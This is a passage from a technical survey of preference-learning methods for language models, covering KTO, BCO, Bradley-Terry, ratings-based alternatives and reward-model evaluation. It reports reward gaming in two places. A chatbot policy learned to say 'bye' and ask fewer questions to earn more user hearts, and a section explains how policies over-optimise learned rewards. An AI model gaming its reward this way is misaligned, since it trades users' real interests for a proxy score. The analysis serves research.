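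Other results are mixed. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts KTO to a model that generates text by gradually filling in masked words. The KTO-trained model's answers beat the starting model's 65.9% and 62.3% of the time on two datasets, compared with 57.2% and 60.3% for a model trained on about 350,000 pairs. The two models trained on different data, which could explain the difference. *Safe at the Margins* (2025), a study of safety training in Singlish, found that rewards and gradients became unstable during KTO training and suggests that the reference point may be the cause.

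### Training a classifier on thumbs

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, replace KTO's loss with an ordinary classifier's. With $r = \beta\rho_\pi(x,y)$ for the implicit reward, their method, BCO, uses the loss $-\log\sigma(r - \delta)$ for a thumbs up and $-\log\sigma(\delta - r)$ for a thumbs down. For a preferred response with implicit reward $r_w$ and a rejected one with $r_l$,

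$$\big(1 + e^{-(r_w - \delta)}\big)\big(1 + e^{r_l - \delta}\big) > 1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}.$$

Taking logarithms shows that the sum of the two classifier losses is always greater than the DPO loss. A low classifier loss therefore guarantees a low DPO loss, although minimising one does not necessarily minimise the other.

The shift $\delta$ tightens this bound. If the implicit rewards are 4 for the preferred response and 2 for the rejected one, the DPO loss is 0.13. The classifier loss is 2.1 with no shift and 0.63 with a shift of 3, halfway between the rewards. Because thumbs up and down ratings don't come in pairs, BCO uses one shift for all prompts, halfway between the average implicit rewards of the approved and rejected responses. According to *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026), the shift also keeps gradients informative across examples.

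The link to DPO assumes that approved and rejected responses come from the same mix of prompts. If a model writes well but codes badly, most thumbs up will concern writing and most thumbs down will concern code. Jung and colleagues correct for this by training a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether a label is a thumbs up. They multiply the loss of each thumbs down by

$$\frac{P(\text{thumbs up} \mid x)}{P(\text{thumbs down} \mid x)}.$$

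This gives approved and rejected responses equal total weight within each prompt. In the earlier example with approval rates of 95% and 88%, the multiplier is about 11. Using it in a classifier that has no shift raises A's share from 53% to 69%, close to the correct 73%.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on thumbs simulated from the scores in UltraFeedback, counting a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs up and anything lower as a thumbs down. They trained the 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM 2 on labels for GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses and compared its answers with GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Its win rate was 12.2% with the plain classifier, 13.8% with the shift, 14.8% with the prompt weights and 16.2% with both. KTO did not improve StableLM on two of the three simulated datasets.

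On Anthropic's paired data, KTO achieved only about half of DPO's gain, while the classifier with a shift came much closer to DPO. But all methods used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a fifth of the rate Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO, so these experiments may understate what KTO can do.

### Reactions from real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used reactions from people chatting with Meta AI. Users could add a heart to a message, and about 0.1% of messages received one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, 100,000 of them positive, treating a heart as a positive label and its absence as a negative one. Collecting that many positive examples would take about 100 million messages at that rate.

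They then trained a 70-billion-parameter policy on this reward and on helpfulness and safety rewards derived from pairwise comparisons. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a small weight on the heart reward raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% (95% interval 0.7% to 18.7%). A weight three times as large raised it by 28%, but the helpfulness score fell by 16%.

The policy also learned to end conversations. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% with the larger weight, and the policy asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often give a heart as a conversation ends, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. Comparing two replies at the same point in a conversation would have tested whether people preferred the farewell itself.

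The reward model still predicted user behaviour well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. The study shows that unpaired reactions can steer a large model towards responses that get more of those reactions, but not how pairwise comparisons of the same messages would have performed.

### Is there a guarantee for thumbs?

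There seems to be no sample-complexity theorem for KTO, or for training a policy on single thumbs, like those for pairs and rankings. Existing theory does give a guarantee for a separate reward model if everyone uses the same threshold on every prompt, because each thumb is then a comparison with a fixed imaginary response. Zhu and colleagues' argument for pairs applies, with one response's features replacing the difference between two responses' features and the threshold added as an extra weight. The error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, as it does for pairs.

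This fails if each prompt has its own threshold and only one label. There are then as many unknown thresholds as labels, so collecting more prompts doesn't help unless we assume something about how thresholds vary.

KTO's loss is a further obstacle because, as with contradictory comparisons, it has no balance point when the weights are equal and the reference point is fixed. We therefore can't use it to tell whether 60% or 90% of people approve of a response. The classifier loss has a balance point at the log-odds of approval, but a policy may be unable to reach it.

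The closest theorem concerns numerical ratings. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) assume that a rating is the sum of a learnable reward, noise, and an arbitrary offset that depends only on the prompt. They compare fitting the ratings directly with fitting differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt. With a finite set of candidate reward functions, the error bound for direct fitting includes a term that more data can't remove, because the candidates may all fail to match the offset. Taking differences cancels the offset, so the bound for that method has no such term. For linear rewards, neither method is always better, since differences can be noisier when the offset is small. Lee and colleagues leave logistic losses for future work.

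### When each format has done better

Comparisons have done better when a developer already has pairs and the task is moderately difficult for the model, as in the tuned ArenaHard tests. Pairwise fitting also helps when each prompt has many ratings. Lee and colleagues generated 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and used three existing reward models as raters. For all three raters, with at least 64 ratings per training prompt, a scorer fitted to the differences between ratings chose better responses than one fitted to the ratings. At 512 ratings, fitting to differences reduced the loss of reward by 10% to 24%.

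In Lee and colleagues' simulations, separate ratings did better than comparisons when responses of different quality rarely appeared under the same prompt and the prompt had no effect on the ratings. In that case, comparisons within a prompt contain little information. KTO has done better than DPO on split pairs in its developers' own tests, especially without supervised training, and it can use very unbalanced labels. When users give only single reactions, DPO can't be applied directly, which leaves KTO, a classifier such as BCO or a separate reward model.

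Developers can also combine comparisons with ratings. Viano and colleagues supplement each comparison with a numerical estimate of how much better the preferred response is. If these estimates are accurate, their bound does not grow exponentially with the reward range, as DPO's does. In tests on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, their two best methods outperformed methods that used only comparisons or only ratings. However, a thumbs up or down is a much cruder rating than these estimates, and the bound still requires two responses per prompt.

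## Does the choice of preference model change how well a reward generalises?

The choice of preference model usually has only a small effect on how well a reward generalises. In most tests that keep the data and base model fixed, replacing Bradley-Terry changes accuracy on unseen pairs by about two points or less. The largest exception is a seven-point gain for one small model. Better data or a different base model often makes a bigger difference. Accuracy on unseen pairs also does not reliably predict the policy that a reward will produce, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on how far apart they are.

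### When the right order is enough

Suppose a developer generates 500 responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N sampling. Only the order of the scores matters. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, call a reward model order-consistent if it ranks any two responses as the true reward does:

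$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1) - \hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0.$$

Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward passes this test. Bradley-Terry is also meant to predict how often people prefer one response to another. Sun and colleagues argue that an ordinary classifier is enough. They split each pair, label the preferred response 1 and the rejected one 0, and train the classifier to predict the label from a single response. They use its log-odds as the score.

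For a given prompt, this classifier estimates how often a response beats a randomly chosen rival. A response with a higher true score beats every rival more often, so the order survives but the gaps change. In the sky example, suppose the rivals come from the reference policy, which produces A, B and C 20%, 50% and 30% of the time. With unlimited data, the classifier would give these scores, and a KL penalty of $\beta = 1$ would lead to these policies:

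| Response | True score | Classifier's score | Policy from true scores | Policy from classifier's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.11 | 50% | 45% |
| B | 1 | 0.27 | 46% | 49% |
| C | −1 | −1.27 | 4% | 6% |

Best-of-N sampling would choose the same response with either set of scores. KL-penalised training would give different policies, and the one trained on the classifier's scores produces B more often than A. The argument from order therefore applies to best-of-N sampling but not to standard RLHF.

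Sun and colleagues also prove that a model which agrees with the labels will mostly agree with the true order, but the result requires very accurate labels. In one setting, the theorem guarantees the correct order on 75% of pairs only if the model agrees with 99.75% of the labels and annotators pick the better response at least 97% of the time on every pair.

### Does a neural Bradley-Terry model find the true reward?

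Bradley-Terry scores are easier to estimate for chatbots than for individual responses, because each chatbot appears in many more comparisons. Sun and colleagues describe a public leaderboard with 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, and each model took part in over 26,000 on average. Estimating $N$ separate scores requires at least on the order of $N \log N$ random comparisons, but a preference dataset with $N$ responses usually has only $N/2$. A reward model therefore has to rely on features that responses share.

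Their convergence theorem covers a neural network that reads a fixed embedding, a list of $d$ numbers representing the prompt and response. As the number of comparisons $n$ grows, the error in the predicted win rates shrinks at least as fast as

$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)s}{(1+\alpha)s + d}},$$

ignoring logarithms and constants. Here $s$ measures how smoothly the true reward varies with the embedding, and a larger $\alpha$ means that near-certain preferences are rarer. The theorem also assumes that training comes close to the best possible fit.

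This shows that the learned reward converges to the true reward, up to an added constant, but the guaranteed rate is very slow. With $s = 2$, $\alpha = 1$ and 100 dimensions, the exponent is $-4/104$, so halving the bound takes about 67 million times as many comparisons. Language model embeddings often have thousands of dimensions, which makes the guaranteed rate even slower. In practice, reward models learn much faster than the bound guarantees, probably because the reward depends on far fewer features than the embedding contains.

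### Near-certain preferences

In Sun and colleagues' theorem, as in the earlier bounds, converting win rates into score gaps magnifies errors by $1/\big(p(1-p)\big)$. Ziwei Xu and Mohan Kankanhalli examine what this does to predictions about other pairs in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*. Under Bradley-Terry, the win rates of A against B and of B against C determine the win rate of A against C. A small change in the first changes the last by

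$$\frac{\partial p_{AC}}{\partial p_{AB}} = \frac{p_{AC}(1-p_{AC})}{p_{AB}(1-p_{AB})}.$$

Suppose A and C are good answers, B is a bad one, and A and C each beat B 99% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model predicts an even split between A and C. If A's win rate against B rises to 99.9%, the model predicts that A beats C 91% of the time. A rise of 0.9 percentage points against B has moved the prediction for A against C by 41 points. If A and C had each beaten B only 60% of the time, the same 0.9-point rise would have moved that prediction by less than one point.

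Plackett-Luce has the same weakness because it uses the same odds. In a ranking of all three responses, A's chance of coming first rises from 49.7% to 90.9%.

Label errors can cause changes of this size. Suppose the true win rates against B are 99.9% for A and 99% for C, and annotators reverse 1% of their answers. The recorded rates become 98.9% and 98.0%, and the model predicts that A beats C 65% of the time instead of 91%. More data with the same error rate wouldn't correct this, but direct comparisons of A with C would help.

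### Classifiers against Bradley-Terry in 12,000 runs

Sun and colleagues tested their classifiers on responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without extra supervised training. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. An existing reward model played the part of the human annotator, and its scores also counted as the truth. The researchers compared three learners on the same fixed embeddings:

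- a small neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss
- a small neural network trained as a classifier
- a set of decision trees, also trained as a classifier.

Each learner then picked the best of 500 responses to unseen prompts. Comparing the two neural networks comes close to isolating the effect of the loss, while comparisons with the decision trees also involve a different type of learner.

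The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry. In tests where 5% to 38% of the labels were wrong, Bradley-Terry did better only when fewer than 10% were wrong. In a separate test with the noise level fixed, the classifiers did better throughout the range from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

The simulated annotator preferred the better response with probability $\sigma(b\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the true score gap and $b$ sets the annotator's reliability. This is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula, so misspecification can't explain the classifiers' lead. They must have learned better from limited, noisy data. Bradley-Terry also did best with the cleanest labels, where preferences were closest to certain, so the sensitivity that Xu and Kankanhalli describe did not stop it from picking good responses in this test.

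These results may not carry over to ordinary reward models. The embeddings in this experiment stayed fixed, whereas developers usually train the whole language model, which changes how it represents the text. Best-of-N sampling also depends only on ordering responses correctly, which is what Sun and colleagues designed the classifier to do.

### Comparing answers to different questions

Neither loss requires both responses to answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues therefore had the simulated annotator compare responses across randomly paired prompts, which produced better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt.

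Two responses to the same prompt are often similar in quality, so the annotator's choice is close to random. If scores within a prompt are normally distributed with variance 1, an annotator with $b = 1$ labels 67.5% of pairs correctly. If the average score also varies between prompts with variance 1, pairs from different prompts have larger score gaps on average, and the annotator labels 72.5% of them correctly.

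Comparing responses across prompts helped more when the responses to each prompt were similar. When the researchers chose the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, comparisons within a prompt often failed to produce a useful reward model, and comparisons across prompts helped a great deal. When they chose the best and worst of the ten, comparing across prompts made little difference. Randomly chosen pairs had score gaps close to those of the middle-ranked pairs, so ordinary datasets may have the same problem.

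The simulated annotator scores every response on one scale, an advantage that people lack. A person would have to decide whether an answer about tax is better than an unrelated poem, and different people might apply different standards. An experiment with human annotators would need to show that they can make such comparisons consistently.

### Vectors, ratings and distributions

Researchers have compared three other alternatives directly with Bradley-Terry. The first is the general preference embedding, which gives each response a vector instead of a score. Zhang and colleagues trained both models on the same set of about 80,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response.

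| Base model | Bradley-Terry | Embeddings with 2 to 8 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 74.9 | 80.3 to 82.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6 | 91.4 to 91.9 |

The embedding model's ability to represent cycles can't explain these gains, because one score per response is enough to order a single pair correctly. The vectors may instead make training easier or give the small model useful extra capacity. The gain on Llama also depends on the embedding model's settings. Zhang and colleagues tried 16 versions, with different numbers of coordinates and ways of scaling them. On Llama, three scored below Bradley-Terry, while on Gemma all 16 scored at least five points above it.

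The second alternative is regression, which trains a model to predict a numerical rating by minimising the squared error. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both ratings and preferences for the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated each response on a five-point scale, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers gave these three answers a strength $m$ of 1, 2 or 3 and tried three forms of the Bradley-Terry loss. With $g$ for the preferred response's lead in score, they are:

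$$\text{plain: } -\log\sigma(g), \qquad \text{margin: } -\log\sigma(g - m), \qquad \text{scaled: } -m\log\sigma(g).$$

The margin version trains for a larger gap between the two rewards when the preference is stronger. The scaled version gives a strong preference up to three times the weight of a slight one. With Llama 3.1 70B, the plain and margin versions both scored 91.5 on RewardBench, the scaled version scored 92.7, and regression on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. Sampling error alone is about half a point at scores this high, so regression and the scaled version were effectively tied.

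Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than using all the information in the labels. Using both kinds of label worked better than using either alone, and a scaled Bradley-Terry model initialised from the regression model scored 93.7. However, the experiment changed the labels along with the loss, and the preference data excluded near-ties and pairs on which annotators disagreed widely.

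The third alternative predicts a distribution of ratings. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a language model's next-word probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 as the probabilities of those ratings. The predicted chance that one response beats another is the chance that its rating is higher when both ratings are drawn independently. For example, if one response gets a 7 with probability 60% and a 5 otherwise, and the other always gets a 6, the first wins 60% of the time. Training maximises the predicted chance of the recorded preference, and the average rating serves as the final score.

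Replacing this loss with Bradley-Terry, and changing nothing else, lowered the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's results by 1.1% to 2.1% across the benchmarks. The paper's main reported gain of 2.9% over earlier reward models also reflects a different base model and different training data.

In a further role-play test with a seven-billion-parameter model, the ordinal model averaged 64.3, compared with 63.5 for plain Bradley-Terry and 64.2 for Bradley-Terry with a margin. Labelling the responses "good", "normal" or "bad" as well raised the ordinal model's average to 65.4. As in the experiment with ratings, much of the improvement came from recording more information about the responses than which one won.

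### What do the strongest reward models use?

Some of the strongest recent reward models use the plain Bradley-Terry loss. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used it to train eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Their Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model in their main comparison, which has 70 billion parameters.

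*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark in which most tasks require picking the one correct response out of four. The same Skywork model had the paper's highest score, 84.1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scored 79.5.

Liu and colleagues also compared an earlier Skywork reward model with variants that used a modified loss, all built on Gemma 2 27B. The original had the highest average score, but the best variant trailed it by only 0.2 points. They limit their conclusion to that family of models.

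Another approach, the generative reward model, doesn't produce a score but writes a critique of two responses and then names the better one. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), developers now mainly train such models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for naming the response that people chose and 0 for naming the other. This objective assumes neither Bradley-Terry nor Plackett-Luce. The model maximises its expected reward by always naming the response that people are more likely to prefer, whether that likelihood is 55% or 95%, so the objective doesn't reward it for learning how strong a preference is.

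A correct choice also doesn't show that the critique is sound. When the researchers compared the models' critiques with human ones, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with a flawed critique. Adding a reward for critiques that resembled the human ones made the choices more accurate.

Models that reason before judging have an advantage on hard questions. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 80.0, while OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86.2 at its highest reasoning setting. The comparison is weak evidence about the preference model, since the two systems differ in nearly every other respect.

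### Data and base model

The Skywork models show how much can change while the loss stays the same. Each row below compares averages on one set of benchmarks:

| What changed | Lower average | Higher average |
|---|---|---|
| Size: Qwen3 with 0.6 or 8 billion parameters | 70.9 | 79.3 |
| Base model: Qwen3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3 | 85.8 |
| Data: starting set alone, or with extra pairs that people checked using search and other tools | 71.0 | 74.2 |

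An earlier Skywork model, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 69.1, 16.7 points below its successor. The newer model was trained on 26 million selected pairs, compared with about 80,000 for the earlier one. Some training settings also changed, so the data may not account for the whole gain.

More data helped only after careful selection. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked preference pairs, the resulting model was no better than their starting model. In another experiment, a model trained on about 290,000 selected pairs, 1.8% of an early version of the dataset, beat the best earlier open model. Selection by AI judges alone raised the starting model's score by 0.1 points, while selection by people raised it by 2.3.

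Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on the original RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. A leaderboard therefore can't show which loss is best. Comparing losses requires a test that holds the base model and data fixed, and even then the loss that performs best on one base model may not do so on another.

### Why a more accurate reward can train a worse policy

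A better score on held-out pairs doesn't always lead to a better policy. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. Zhang and colleagues' embedding model shows a similar pattern. They trained Llama 3 8B separately with this model and with Bradley-Terry, then compared the resulting policies' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The embedding model gave the higher raw win rate in all 12 matched comparisons, but Bradley-Terry was ahead in 10 of them after correction for length. Policies trained with the embedding model wrote longer answers, in one case averaging 3,249 tokens instead of 1,969.

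One cause is over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the reward model's score while true quality falls. Suppose one response in a thousand contains a trick that the reward model badly overrates. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include such a response, so the error barely affects measured accuracy. But the highest-scoring response contains the trick 0.4% of the time when chosen from four samples and 63% of the time when chosen from 1,000. If responses with the trick score 10 points above all others, a policy trained with $\beta = 1$ will produce them 96% of the time.

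Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how well learned rewards hold up under optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They treated one reward model as the truth and trained others on its judgments. As they optimised against the trained models, the score from the original model rose and then fell.

A second cause is that accuracy ignores the distances between scores. Noam Razin and colleagues study this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). They prove that learning is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes, even if it ranks all the responses correctly. For a policy that stores a separate log-odds for each response, the gradient for response $y$ is

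$$\pi(y)\big(\hat r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. If the scores barely vary, every gradient is close to zero.

In the sky example, scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 rank A, B and C correctly, while scores of 1, 2 and −1 wrongly put B above A. But one small gradient step from the reference policy, ignoring the KL penalty, raises the true reward about 190 times as much with the second set as with the first. The inaccurate scores help early on because they strongly discourage C. They would later push the policy towards B, so accuracy still matters if training continues.

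Some algorithms remove part of this effect. GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, so multiplying every score by 100 changes nothing. But when the true scores are almost equal, this division magnifies the reward model's errors.

The spread of a reward model's scores depends on the policy that writes the responses, so the same reward model can train one policy well and another poorly. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark predicted best-of-N sampling performance well, but that performance in reinforcement learning could drop sharply if the reward model and the policy came from different model families. They advise against choosing a reward model just because it tops a leaderboard.

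The training algorithm can matter more than the preference loss. Wang and colleagues used their best reward model to train Llama 3.1 70B with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. On Arena Hard, the starting model scored 55.7, the PPO model 58.6 and the REINFORCE model 85.0. Three versions of DPO, matching the plain, margin and scaled losses, scored between 52.6 and 52.9, so changing the preference loss made almost no difference here.

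### Implicit and explicit rewards

DPO's weak result doesn't by itself show that implicit rewards generalise badly. The other two methods also collected new responses during training and used a reward model trained on ratings as well as preferences. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), a second paper by Razin and colleagues, compares explicit and implicit rewards trained with the same data, loss and language model, so they differ only in how the model computes the score.

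An explicit reward model applies one set of weights to its internal representation of the whole response. An implicit reward is the sum of the log-ratios of the response's tokens. Razin and colleagues find that implicit rewards depend more on the exact words, and so often generalise worse, particularly when the wording changes.

Suppose people prefer "Yes" to "No" as the answer to a set of questions, and the reward must then compare "Certainly" with "Never". A language model computes each word's probability from the representation of the prompt, $h(x)$, and a separate output vector for that word. If training changes only the output vectors, the difference in log-probability is

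$$\log\pi(\text{Yes}\mid x) - \log\pi(\text{No}\mid x) = (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}})^\top h(x).$$

The DPO loss for this pair changes the vectors for "Yes" and "No" but not those for "Certainly" and "Never", so the implicit reward learns nothing about the second pair. An explicit reward model can transfer the preference because its representations of "Yes" and "Certainly" are probably similar. In real training, the internal representations also change, so the implicit reward can transfer some of the preference too.

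Another proposed explanation is that an implicit reward model must be able to write good responses, which is often harder than recognising them. Razin and colleagues argue against this because a policy only has to change the relative probabilities of two responses to rank them correctly, and both can remain too unlikely for it ever to write them.

KTO's reward is also a log-ratio of token probabilities, so the same weakness should affect it, although its different loss might change how much.
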